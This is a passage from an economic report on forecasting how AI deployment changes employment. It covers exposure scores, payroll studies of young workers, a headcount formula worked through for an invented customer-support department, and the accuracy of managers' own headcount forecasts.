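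The outcome also differs from displacement because it covers unemployment from any cause and misses people who moved straight to another job or never claimed benefits. An exposure score rates an occupation once rather than monthly, so much of what the twelve scores explain is probably lasting differences between kinds of work, such as construction workers being on benefits more often than office staff. The data also end before ChatGPT's release. In the combined model, a higher score for exposure to language models was associated with slightly lower unemployment risk. That seems reasonable for a decade in which such models did little office work, but it is hardly useful for predicting job losses among support agents in 2027.

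### The payroll study of young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP to track between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month at firms that were ADP clients throughout January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by Eloundou's scores and divided them into quintiles, from least to most exposed.

From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two quintiles most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89/110 ≈ 0.81). This 19% gap is the Stanford estimate cited earlier as a measure of people whom employers never hired.

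The November 2025 version of the study gave a 16% relative fall, which is not directly comparable with the newer figure of 19%. The 16% came from a regression that adjusted for changes affecting each firm as a whole, while the 19% is a simple comparison of growth rates. On the newer measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap comes mainly from reduced hiring of young workers, with no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job loss. Employment in the most exposed quintile grew by about 4% across all ages, compared with 6% overall. Young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks outright, and was flat or rising where people use it more as a helper.

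Critics dispute how much of this is due to AI. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and young graduates may be struggling for other reasons, such as schooling lost in the pandemic. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles halved, from 18 percentage points to 9. In a sample that starts in 2021, it fell from 19 points to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They reply that controlling for education may remove some of AI's effect, since AI is best at the written, codified knowledge that formal education teaches. They also find a gap among occupations with few graduates, which is harder to attribute to schooling. Their data can't separate the two explanations for graduate jobs, so the size of AI's effect on those jobs is uncertain.

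*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) raises a related objection, that the decline started too early. In the payroll data, young workers in the most exposed occupations had gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed by mid-2020, during the pandemic, and have lost about 30 since. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic gain and were complete by November 2022, when a simple return to normal should have stopped. The remaining 17 points came later, and the fall continued after interest rates had peaked. This is a good argument that the end of the pandemic boom doesn't explain the whole decline, though other slow changes could have the same timing.

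Remote work is one possible explanation for the link between AI exposure and hiring, since it may make employers less willing to take on beginners. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link. In the payroll data, the same adjustment only shrinks the gap from 18 points to 15. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements. In British job advertisements, Henseke and colleagues initially found that all nine raters' scores were associated with fewer new postings after 2022. After they accounted for remote work, seven of the nine were associated with significantly more postings, so a researcher who used only one rater could have reported either result.

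ADP's clients may also be unrepresentative. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. The two sources agree for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where recent changes to the survey's weights make comparison difficult. Other US evidence is also mixed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which Brynjolfsson directs, cites one study that links exposure to rising employment in some sectors and another that finds less early-career hiring, though part of that trend may have begun before ChatGPT.

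Exposure scores seem to have identified the occupations where hiring of young people fell, which is more than they had done before. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured a causal effect, and how much of the fall would have happened without AI is still unknown.

### Why one firm is different

Even a score that perfectly predicted the average change in employment for every occupation would be little help in predicting the change at one employer. Suppose these averages vary across occupations with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and firms vary around their occupation's average with a standard deviation of 20 points, as assumed earlier. The score would then explain 5²/(5² + 20²) = 25/425, or about 6%, of the variation between firms. For a department of 400 agents, it would reduce the typical error from about 82 agents to 80.

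A published score has one value per occupation, so every employer of support agents gets the same 60%, including a bank that has already automated its phone lines and a furniture shop that never will. Evidence that the scores are valid across occupations comes from comparing, for example, support agents with electricians and nurses. A forecaster at one firm needs to know why two support departments would fare differently, which a single score per occupation cannot show.

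Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not match employers in ADP's payroll data to data on which of them had adopted AI, because ADP's firm identifiers are anonymous. They compared states instead and found that employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states that use Claude most. This suggests that adoption matters, but people in high-use states differ in other ways too, so studies of adopting firms are better evidence.

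Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared more and less exposed groups of young workers within the same firms. The estimates still suggested a decline in employment, but their precision varied with the sample, and they were more sensitive than the headline gap to how the researchers cleaned the data. Estimates this unstable across thousands of firms are a poor guide to what will happen at a single firm.

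The 19% is an average over many occupations and employers, and it accumulated over three and a half years. If 80 of the invented firm's 400 agents are aged 22 to 25, applying the 19% directly would predict about 15 fewer young agents than otherwise. But the firm might cut its entry-level hiring to zero in one year or leave it unchanged.

The firm can use the method by replacing O\*NET's general task list with its own enquiry categories, taking time shares from its call logs, and scoring each category against the system it plans to buy. That removes the errors that come from treating its agents as average.

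### How quickly scores go out of date

Eloundou's raters judged what language models could do in early 2023, and economists still use the results, including for the main charts in the payroll study. Lund and colleagues estimate that the best models have since gained about 26% on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. That gain doesn't convert into a share of tasks, but the support agents show how better models can change a job's score. In 2023 a chatbot could not reset a password without special software. The rubric in *Who Counts as Exposed?* assumes a 2026 system that can work in a browser with the worker's own login. If the firm's agents reset passwords on a web page, that task moves from E2 to E1 and the job's score rises from 60% to 70%, although the job hasn't changed.

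The task lists also become outdated. Frank and colleagues note that O\*NET updates each occupation only every five years, so a list could easily miss a new duty such as checking the AI system's answers before they go out.

Re-scoring the tasks with a newer model changes both the AI being assessed and the rater, so any rise in scores would come partly from better AI and partly from the new rater's different habits. The Northwestern researchers warn that re-running the old rubric with a new model introduces a systematic bias. To measure progress, a forecaster should have one rater score the tasks twice, once for the older system and once for the newer one.

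Testing AI on the work itself avoids some of this. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT collected more than 17,000 evaluations from workers who judged AI's output on text-based tasks from their own jobs. Their preliminary results show little sign of "crashing waves", in which AI's abilities surge suddenly on a few tasks, as opposed to "rising tides", in which AI improves more gradually across many. If that pattern holds, the invented firm should expect several of its scores to rise gradually between the forecast and the launch, including those for some tasks now rated E0.

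The firm can run a small version of the same test. It could give the system 1,000 of last month's enquiries, have experienced agents mark the answers without knowing who wrote them, and repeat the test with the version it will deploy. A forecast written in January for a September launch should give the date and model version behind its 60% figure.

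## Turning saved work into a change in headcount

With an exposure score of 60%, the firm knows what share of its agents' time the AI system could affect. To get from there to a number of jobs, the forecaster has to estimate how much of that work the firm will hand over, how much time this will save, and how much work there will be afterwards. One formula combines these quantities:

new headcount / old headcount = (1 − e·a·s)(1 + d)

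Here e is the exposure score, and a is adoption, the share of the exposed work that the firm passes to the system. The fraction of time saved on that work is s, and the fractional change in the volume of work is d, so d = 0.2 means 20% more enquiries. The product of e, a and s is the share of the department's total work time that the system saves. The formula assumes that agents keep working the same hours and that the firm employs as many of them as the work requires.

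### Three cases for the 400 agents

In a middle case, the firm passes half of the exposed work to the system (a = 0.5), which saves 40% of the time that work used to take (s = 0.4). The saving is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12, so the firm needs 12% fewer agents to handle the same number of enquiries, a cut of 48 from 400 posts. The table also shows a low and a high case, with e = 0.6 in all three.

| Case | a | s | Work time saved | Posts lost at the same volume | Change in posts if volume rises 20% | Rise in volume that keeps all 400 posts |
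|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.25 | 0.2 | 3% | 12 | +66 | 3.1% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.4 | 12% | 48 | +22 | 13.6% |
| High | 0.9 | 0.7 | 37.8% | 151 | −101 | 60.8% |

The last column comes from setting the new headcount equal to the old one, which gives 1 + d = 1/(1 − e·a·s). In the middle case, 1/0.88 is 1.136, so a 13.6% rise in enquiries would keep all 400 agents busy. With a 20% rise, the department needs 400 × 0.88 × 1.2, or about 422 agents.

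Because the formula multiplies adoption (a) by time saving (s), errors in the two compound. The low case assumes half the adoption and half the time saving of the middle case, so it gives a quarter of the losses. The exposure score (e) matters less. It is 40% if tasks that need extra software get no credit and 80% if they get full credit, which changes the middle-case loss from 32 posts to 64. Across the plausible values of a and s, the loss ranges from 12 posts to 151.

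To calculate displacement from headcount, the forecaster has to split d into growth that would have happened anyway and growth that the system causes. If enquiries would have risen by 20% without the system, the firm would have needed 480 agents, so the system displaced 58 jobs even though the department grew from 400 to 422. If the new customers came only because the system let the firm cut its prices, the system added 22 jobs.

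### How much work the firm hands over

Firms have been slow to build AI into their main operations. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to grade what the largest listed US companies wrote about AI in their annual reports. By that grading, 11% had integrated AI deeply into their business in 2025 and another 10% used it in production. Across US firms of all sizes, 19.8% told the Census Bureau in late April 2026 that they had used AI in at least one business function in the previous two weeks.

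Yu and colleagues say the pace is slow because the systems have to be accurate enough, firms have to reorganise work around them, and managers have reason to move gradually while they learn what can go wrong. These percentages count firms, and a is a share of the work inside one department, but the same reasons apply there. A head of support might let the system answer delivery questions in the first month but handle refunds only after six months without an expensive mistake.

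Management also affects how much workers in similarly exposed jobs use AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024, in 11 highly exposed occupations including customer support. Where employers neither encouraged chatbots nor supplied tools or training, about 40% of workers had used one at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers did all three, 93% had used one and 28% used one daily.

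Some exposed tasks are hard to hand over because they come attached to others. Chicago Booth Review quotes the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, who call most jobs "bundles of tasks that must be performed together". A customer may phone to reset a password and also complain about a double charge. The system could do the reset, but the agent still has to stay on the line for the complaint, so handing over the reset frees little time. An email that asks only for a reset is much easier to hand over. The firm should therefore probably estimate a separately for phone, email and chat.

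### How much time it saves

The time saving has to account for the time agents spend checking and correcting the system's answers. Suppose an enquiry takes an agent 10 minutes. With the system, the agent spends 3 minutes checking a draft, and one draft in five is bad enough that fixing it takes another 15 minutes. The average is 3 + 15/5 = 6 minutes, so s is 0.4, as in the middle case. If one draft in three is bad, the average rises to 8 minutes and s falls to 0.2. If checking takes a minute and a half and only one draft in ten is bad, the average is 3 minutes and s is 0.7. The firm can measure all of these numbers in a pilot, but not from a vendor's demonstration of how fast the system writes.

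The middle case, a 12% saving, is ambitious by the standard of early chatbots. It would save the average agent 58 minutes of an eight-hour day. Even in the Danish workplaces that provided encouragement, tools and training, only 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. But those chatbots mostly helped a person do the work, and models have improved a lot since 2024. A system that answers customers by itself could save much more, so the Danish figures are weak evidence against the high case.

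Deployment also creates work. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, about 17% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of the chatbots at workplaces with an employer initiative, and about 8% at workplaces without one. The new tasks included reviewing AI output and fitting the tools into existing procedures. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares 26,104 European workers who use a computer at work, holding occupation, industry, education and other characteristics constant. AI users were about 13 percentage points more likely than non-users to report losing tasks and 10 points more likely to report gaining them. The formula has no term for new tasks, so the forecaster has to add them by hand. If six agents spend all their time keeping the system's answers up to date, the middle-case forecast falls from 48 lost posts to 42.

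The same average saving can also have different effects depending on how it is spread across a job. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast the automatic telephone exchange, which took over nearly everything operators did, with a tool that files expense reports for academic economists. The economists would spend more time on the rest of their work and might become more valuable to their employers.

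In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on US firms from 2010 to 2023. They used résumés to find the employees who built AI applications at each firm, then compared descriptions of those applications with the O\*NET tasks of every occupation there. Successful firms may adopt more AI, so the researchers needed a source of adoption unrelated to a firm's prospects. Firms tend to hire from the same universities year after year, so the researchers used growth in the number of AI graduates from the universities where each firm usually recruits.

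When an occupation's average exposure rose by one standard deviation, its share of the firm's employment fell by about 14.5% over five years. When exposure became one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks, the share rose by about 7.5%. Hampole and colleagues cite a customer-service chatbot as a technology that affects most of an occupation's tasks, which points toward job losses among the 400 agents. Their measure misses firms that buy AI from outside, as the invented firm does, and their data mostly predate generative AI. Still, the result suggests that the formula should account for how the saving is spread across tasks, since it gives 48 lost posts whether the 12% saving comes from one task or from all of them.

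### Whether there is more work to do

Hampole and colleagues found that, within firms, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed. But adopting firms also grew, which roughly offset these losses and left the most exposed jobs slightly ahead. In the formula, this growth belongs in d.

A firm can grow by cutting prices, but this would do little to preserve jobs in an in-house support department. Suppose support wages are a tenth of the firm's costs. A 12% saving on support then cuts total costs by 1.2%. Even if the firm passes all of that on to customers, the 1.2% price cut would have to bring in 13.6% more business to keep the 400 agents, and very few products respond that strongly to price. At a call-centre company that sells only support, wages might be 70% of costs. The same 12% saving would let the company cut its prices by 8.4%, and each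 1% off the price would have to raise sales by only about 1.6%. The same AI system could therefore more easily leave jobs intact at the contractor than at the firm, provided the contractor's clients don't buy an AI system instead.

Managers can also raise d themselves, by shortening queues so that callers who used to hang up get through, or by having agents phone customers who are about to cancel. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other job tasks. The system can also increase enquiries by accident. If one customer in seven has to write again because the first answer was useless, enquiries rise by 14%, and the department keeps all its agents without improving its service.

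A forecaster can ask managers which of these options they will take, or look at what happened at other firms that adopted similar technology.

### Firms that bought robots

Industrial robots have the longest firm-level record, and firms that bought them mostly hired more people. In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) identified 598 robot adopters among 55,390 French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015 and compared them with other firms in the same industry and area, allowing for initial size and productivity. Value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) grew about 20% more at the adopters, and total hours worked grew 10.9% more. In the formula's terms, the adopters needed roughly 9% less labour per unit of value added, but their output grew enough that they still hired.

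Some of that growth may not be due to the robots, since a firm that expects to expand has more reason to buy them. VoxEU's *Robots and firms*, by the economists Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, gives an idea of how much this can matter, using an annual survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that had adopted robots by 1998 increased their jobs by more than 50% over the next 18 years, while firms that never adopted them cut jobs by more than 20%. But the adopters were already larger and more productive before they bought robots. When the economists gave more weight to non-adopters that resembled the adopters, they estimated that robots raised output by 20–25% within four years and employment by around 10%.

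Other kinds of automation seem worse for staff. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020), in *Firm-Level Automation*, found that Dutch firms that automate grow faster than other firms, but that their employment growth slows markedly around the time they automate. Spending on automation tends to come in bursts, and in *What happens to workers at firms that automate?* the same team used the timing of these bursts to follow individual employees. Workers already at the firm became more likely to leave, and over five years they lost wages worth 9% of one year's earnings, mainly because they worked fewer days. According to a summary by the Public Policy Institute (2025), older workers and those with a mid-level education bore most of the losses, and workers had no such losses after firms invested in computers. A firm can therefore push people out while its headcount grows, and a forecast of net headcount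 would miss those departures.

### Firms that adopted generative AI

Studies of generative AI give answers from a clear fall in employment to a clear rise, partly because they define an adopter differently.

Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to monthly records of pay and hours, and compared workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots with other workplaces before and after ChatGPT's release. By December 2024 total hours had not diverged between the two groups, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2%, or 8 agents in a department of 400. Young workers' share of employment had fallen in exposed Danish occupations, as it had in the US, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. Estimates for customer support alone were close to zero but much less certain.

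Economists at Denmark's central bank got a different answer for the same country. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) used an official survey to find firms that first reported using AI in 2023. They estimated each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022, then measured how far its employment later departed from that trend. Relative to firms that reported no AI use, adopters' employment was 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025. The decline came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Employment in AI-exposed occupations was about 25% below trend, compared with 7% in others.

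The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff. Total employment at large adopters stayed on trend, but some of it moved from exposed occupations to others. This may explain some of the disagreement with Humlum and Vestergaard, though their chatbot study also ends a year earlier. The invented firm has 2,000 employees, so the best guess from the central bank's results is that its support department would shrink while its total headcount stayed about the same.

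Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shortfall. The firms that adopt AI may be the same ones that plan to stay lean. The method also projects two years of growth nearly three years ahead. Small firms rarely keep growing at the rate of their best years, so if the adopters had been growing unusually fast, their projected paths would be too steep. The gap would then widen steadily, which is what the economists found. Adopters and non-adopters followed their trends almost identically before 2023, which is some reassurance, but the economists had estimated the trends from those same years.

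In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) counted a US firm as an adopter once it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. They found 10,433 adopters among about 281,000 firms. Junior employment at adopters and other firms had moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at the adopters, to about 9% below the comparison firms after six quarters, while senior employment showed no break in trend. Again the adopters hired fewer people, and their junior workers left at a lower rate than before.

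The fall began within months of ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers stopped hiring for roles they expected AI to take over, though they can't test this with their data. If so, managers were acting on guesses of a and s, and some would hire again if the guesses proved too high. A forecaster who asked those managers in 2023 would have predicted the headcount correctly but given the wrong reason for it.

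The review-date method that Raymond and Dillon used for Copilot best guards against the possibility that adopters were different to begin with. Firms that adopted because of their review dates cut hiring of junior software engineers by roughly 40% and did not change hiring of experienced ones. The firms averaged 8,000 employees, so the missing technical hires came to less than 0.2% of headcount a quarter. The study covers a single tool and mostly programmers, so the 40% doesn't apply to support agents.

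The most optimistic result comes from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software and can see what its customers spend on AI. Kharazian (2026), in *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*, reports that among more than 21,000 US firms, those that adopted AI increased headcount by 10.2% over two years. Heavy spenders account for all of the increase, and their entry-level headcount grew by 12%. Kharazian acknowledges that the adopters were already larger, faster-growing and more likely to have venture capital. A start-up that has just raised money tends to hire people and buy AI in the same year, so I would not expect a mature firm to grow by 10% because it spent heavily on AI. Raymond and Dillon also found that firms in their sample that later adopted Copilot were hiring more before it existed.

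In all three studies that found reductions, firms made them by hiring less. A firm that cuts jobs this way can shrink only as fast as people leave. About 100 agents leave the invented firm each year, so cutting the 151 posts in the high case would take about a year and a half, even with no hiring. A forecast that the firm will reach the high case twelve months after deployment therefore implies at least 51 layoffs.

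### Jobs lost at rival firms

When an adopter wins business by cutting its prices, that business may come from its rivals, and a forecast for the adopter alone misses the jobs the rivals lose. Suppose the invented firm has four rivals of the same size, each with 400 support agents, and customers in total buy no more than before. The firm deploys the system, saves 12% of its support work, cuts its prices and wins 20% more business, all from the other four. Its own department grows from 400 agents to 422, while each rival loses 5% of its business and 20 agents. Employment across the five firms falls by 58, from 2,000 agents to 1,942, even though an accurate forecast for the adopter alone would predict 22 new jobs.

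The French data show the same thing on a larger scale. Acemoglu and colleagues measured how much each manufacturer's sales overlapped with those of firms that bought robots. When adoption among a firm's competitors rose by 10 percentage points, the firm's employment fell by about 2.5%. They estimate that the average rise in robot adoption, 20 points, reduced industry employment by 3.2%, because growth at the adopters added 0.7% and competition from them subtracted 3.9%. Forecasts covering only the adopters' own payrolls would have included the 0.7% gain and missed the 3.9% loss.

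Economists have found job losses at rivals of robot adopters in several countries, though their estimates of the net effect on jobs differ. In Spain, non-adopters lose about 10% of their jobs when robot users' share of an industry's sales rises from zero to half. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, in *Robots and Workers*, found job gains at Dutch robot adopters and losses at their competitors between 2009 and 2020. *Robots and Work* reports that, in US manufacturing from 2010 to 2022, employment at plants that adopted robots rose 15% relative to similar plants without them and fell at non-adopters, but the two effects roughly cancelled out across each industry. It is therefore fairly safe to expect some job losses at rivals, but not to assume that they always exceed the adopter's gains.

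These losses also distort comparisons between adopters and non-adopters. In the five-firm example, the adopter's department grows by about 5.5% and each rival's shrinks by 5%. An analyst who used the rivals as a benchmark would report that AI raised employment by nearly 11%, about twice the adopter's true gain. The same problem could inflate the 15% figure for US plants and Kharazian's 10.2%.

With AI, the effect may reach occupations that AI barely touches. Hampole and colleagues found that food preparation and serving jobs lost share in total employment because their employers adopted less AI and grew more slowly. Competition may also push firms to automate more than is good for them collectively. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models this problem and finds it worst in industries with many competitors rather than a few dominant firms, which would describe customer support better than search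 engines. However, the model treats all firms as identical, so it cannot show how much one firm would gain at another's expense.

Forecasters at the adopting firm can't know its rivals' payrolls, but they can say where they expect the growth in d to come from. If they expect 20% more enquiries, the effect on workers across the industry depends on whether the firm will win customers from other suppliers or people will buy more of the product. The rivals could use the formula too, with a = 0 and d = −5%, and correctly predict 20 lost posts each. But a rival that buys no AI system has no deployment to assess, so nobody would have to forecast those 80 job losses.

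## How well managers forecast their own headcount

At the invented firm, the head of support and the finance director will decide how much work to give the AI system and what to do with the time it saves. A forecaster could therefore skip the formula and ask them how many support agents the firm will employ a year from now. Economists have asked thousands of managers this kind of question and later compared the answers with what happened. The answers contain information that outsiders lack, but managers still fail to foresee most of what happens to their firm's headcount.

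### Five outcomes and five probabilities

The longest-running US version is the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta has run since 2014 with economists at Stanford and the University of Chicago. *Surveying Business Uncertainty* (Altig, Barrero and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 1,750 US firms had taken part by late 2019 and that most respondents were chief executives or finance chiefs. Respondents report how many people work at the firm now and how many did a year ago. They then write down five possible headcounts for twelve months ahead, from lowest to highest, and give each a probability.

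If the survey covered only the invented firm's support department, the department's manager might answer 300 agents (10% probability), 340 (20%), 360 (40%), 390 (20%) and 410 (10%). The forecast is the probability-weighted average, 361 agents. The standard deviation, about 29 agents, measures how unsure the manager is.

Respondents choose their own five numbers because the researchers found in early trials that fixed ranges distorted the answers. In October 2013 they asked some firms to assign probabilities to fixed ranges of sales growth, from "less than -1%" to "more than 5%". The following month they offered much wider ranges. Among firms that answered both times, average expected growth rose from 1.7% to 5.1%, and the average standard deviation rose from 1.1 to 4.5 points. The firms' prospects had presumably changed little in a month, so most of the increase came from the change in ranges.

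### How close the forecasts come

Altig and colleagues compared managers' growth forecasts with the growth that the same firms reported a year later. A line fitted to the 3,692 pairs for employment had a slope of 0.73, so when one manager forecast growth 10 points higher than another, actual growth was about 7 points higher on average. For sales the slope was 0.59.

Mistakes in reporting a forecast, such as typing errors, lower the slope because they spread out the forecasts without changing the results. Correcting for this in the sales data, by using the respondent's middle outcome as a second reading of the same forecast, raised the slope to 0.87, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. Managers' real expectations may therefore be nearly unbiased. But someone reading an assessment sees only the reported number, errors included, so the uncorrected slope is the better guide to how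 much to rely on it.

On average, the firms forecast employment growth of 0.9% and reported growth of 2.3%. The slope of reported growth on forecast growth was 0.73, so a manager who forecast a 12% cut would on average see employment fall by about 7%. In a group of 400, that is a loss of 28 jobs instead of 48. This correction is only rough, since a manager who has already approved the cut should be more reliable than one who is guessing.

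Individual firms were scattered widely around the average relationship that the slope describes. The forecasts explained 11% of the variation in employment growth and less than 3% of the variation in sales growth. Barrero (2019), in *The Micro and Macro of Managerial Beliefs*, got about 15% for both from the same survey. Actual employment growth had a standard deviation of 16.2 percentage points across firms, and knowing the forecast reduces that to about 15.3. For a group of 400 people, asking the manager would cut the typical error from 65 people to 61, similar to the improvement from a perfect exposure score in the earlier example.

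The invented firm can probably expect somewhat smaller errors, because it is larger than the survey's median firm, which had 139 employees, and larger firms' employment tends to be steadier. Even so, the formula's middle case of 48 posts is smaller than a manager's typical error of 61. A forecaster could predict the effect of AI exactly and still be unable to distinguish it from the other changes in headcount that year.

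Managers still know things that do not show up in the usual data. Barrero compared managers' forecasts of employment growth with predictions based on the firm's recent growth, size, age, industry, region and investment. Adding the manager's forecast to those predictors explained about 7 percentage points more of the variation in employment growth. In interviews with the Atlanta researchers, respondents said they relied on their sales history, talks with important customers and news about their industry. An outsider could reconstruct some of that information, but not what customers said in those talks.

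Managers' expectations go out of date quickly. Between one employment survey and the next, two or three months later, 99% of respondents changed their expected growth. For sales, about half of any unusual optimism or gloom had faded by the next survey. An assessment written in January and not updated before a September launch will probably no longer match what the firm's managers believe.

### Ranges that are too narrow

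Managers do worse at judging how wrong they might be. Barrero used the five sales-growth outcomes and probabilities each manager gave to calculate how large the forecast errors should be, then compared this with the actual errors. The managers' distributions implied an average error of about 4 percentage points, but the actual average was about 18.

Managers put too little probability on missing their forecasts by 10 to 20 points, which happened often. The survey period, 2014 to 2019, was also calm for the US economy, so rare disasters don't explain the gap. Managers were overconfident in every sector and at firms of every size, most of all at the smallest firms. Whether the firm was publicly listed or its chief executive was a major shareholder made no significant difference.

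Managers seem to be less overconfident about employment than about sales. If the managers' ranges in Altig and colleagues' data had been right, their errors on employment growth would have had a standard deviation of about 9 points, going by the survey's summary figures, but the actual figure is about 15. The difference between employment and sales seems reasonable, since a firm controls its hiring but not its customers' orders, and respondents make more mistakes when reporting sales. At the same ratio, the standard deviation of the head of support's forecast would rise from 29 agents to about 50. The forecast of 361 agents would then be quite compatible with a department that still has 400, so the firm should use its own past errors to widen the range before publishing it.

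However, managers who gave wider ranges also tended to make larger errors. When one manager's stated standard deviation for employment growth was 10 points larger than another's, the forecast missed by about 8 points more on average. A union comparing forecasts for two departments could reasonably put more trust in the one with the narrower range, while still treating both ranges as too narrow.

Barrero also found that managers expect current conditions to last longer than they do. For each extra percentage point of sales growth at the time of the forecast, they overestimated the next year's growth by about 0.2 points. If the invented firm sets its no-AI baseline in a quarter when sales are growing 10 points faster than usual, it will expect about 2 points too much growth and, assuming staffing follows sales, plan for about 8 agents too many. Subtracting actual headcount from that baseline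 would then count those 8 jobs as losses from AI, even though they would not have existed without it.

### Forecasts from 35,000 factories

A much larger test comes from *Business-Level Expectations and Uncertainty* (Bloom, Davis and colleagues, 2020). It used the US Census Bureau's 2015 survey of about 35,000 manufacturing plants, which firms were legally required to answer. The survey asked plant managers for five possible outcomes in 2017 and the probability of each. About 85% gave sensible answers about shipments, the value of goods a plant sends out. The economists then looked up the actual shipments in the 2017 manufacturing census.

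Managers' forecasts alone explained 5.0% of the variation in shipment growth from 2015 to 2017. A statistical model explained only 2.3%, although it used three years of past shipment growth, recent changes in employment and investment, and measures of how well the plant was managed. Together they explained 7.0%. The managers beat the model, but the model was weak, and a firm's own analysts could add data from order books and customer contracts to theirs.

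Careless answers may account for much of the managers' apparent inaccuracy. Bloom and colleagues could check this because the plants had also reported their 2015 figures in another survey. When the economists gave more weight to plants whose two reports agreed, the forecasts explained 29% of the variation, and the slope rose from 0.42 to 0.89. Plants that keep accurate records may also be easier to forecast, so more careful answers alone might not improve the results as much. Still, a firm writing an assessment can at least check its starting headcount against payroll.

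The ranges were again too narrow. On average, managers gave a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points for growth over the two years, but the standard deviation of the actual errors was 40.5. Plants with structured management, heavy use of predictive software and more authority for local managers had an average squared error about 40% lower than plants below the median on all three.

These forecasts came from about 25,000 plants, but their errors did not cancel out. The average manager expected shipments to grow by 2.8%, but they fell by 1.7%. Bloom and colleagues point out that the forecast was reasonable at the time, because US manufacturing output had grown by 2.7% a year from 2010 to 2014 before it stalled. Nearly all the managers missed the slowdown, and a sudden jump in what AI can do could also take them all by surprise.

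### What executives expect from AI

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey on AI and headcount, which covered nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It used the Atlanta panel and three similar ones abroad. More than 90% of the executives said that AI had not changed their headcount over the previous three years. Over the next three years, 63% expected no effect, 18% expected a cut of less than 5%, 8% expected a larger cut, and the rest expected AI to add jobs.

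From these answers, the economists calculated an average expected cut of 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. British executives expected the largest cut, 1.4%, and US executives expected 1.2%. Among the British firms that expected cuts and said how they would make them, about two thirds of the reduction was to come from hiring fewer people.

The 0.7% depends on the same kind of preset ranges that distorted answers in the Atlanta trials. Executives chose from five categories, and the economists counted every "large" cut as 7.5% and every "small" one as 2.5%. If the 8% of firms in the "large" category expected cuts of 20%, the average would be about 1.7%. The categories also apply to the whole firm, so an executive at the invented firm would report the loss of 48 support agents as a "small" cut.

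Yotzov and colleagues argue that the executives deserve some trust because their forecasts of total headcount have matched later results. In one of the panels, 40,717 such forecasts were clearly related to actual growth, but the slope was 0.47, so actual differences between firms were only about half as large as forecast. More importantly, a good record on total headcount doesn't show that an executive can forecast the part of the change due to AI.

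Some of the British answers are hard to reconcile with each other. Hotel and restaurant executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 1.8%, more than the national average, yet they expected much smaller gains in sales per employee than executives in most other sectors did. If both forecasts were right, AI would lower their firms' sales. It seems more likely that some of these executives were planning cuts for other reasons and attributed them to AI.

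Executives expect AI to reduce headcount, but employees expect it to increase. When Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to about 3,000 US employees in December 2025, the employees predicted on average that AI would raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years. Hartley and colleagues found that US employees also see a sizeable chance of losing their own jobs to AI, so they may expect their firms to grow while replacing people like them. Nobody has yet compared employees' forecasts with results. Executives know more about budgets, but employees may know better which tasks a system is failing at.

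*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports on a smaller US sample of 734 financial executives. They answered near the end of 2025, mostly through a survey that Duke University runs with two Federal Reserve banks. Companies with at least 500 workers expected AI to cut their employment by 0.7% in 2026, while smaller ones expected a slight increase. Half of the executives said AI would not replace any roles, and 44% named roles that it would.

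The expected shifts between jobs are larger than the net figures. The executives expected the share of their staff doing routine clerical work to fall by more than 2 percentage points by 2028, and growth in technical roles such as engineers and data analysts to offset part of that decline. Large firms expected most of the clerical losses and small firms most of the technical gains, so many of the new jobs would be at different employers from the old ones. For a support agent at a large firm, the forecast of clerical losses is more relevant than the net figure.

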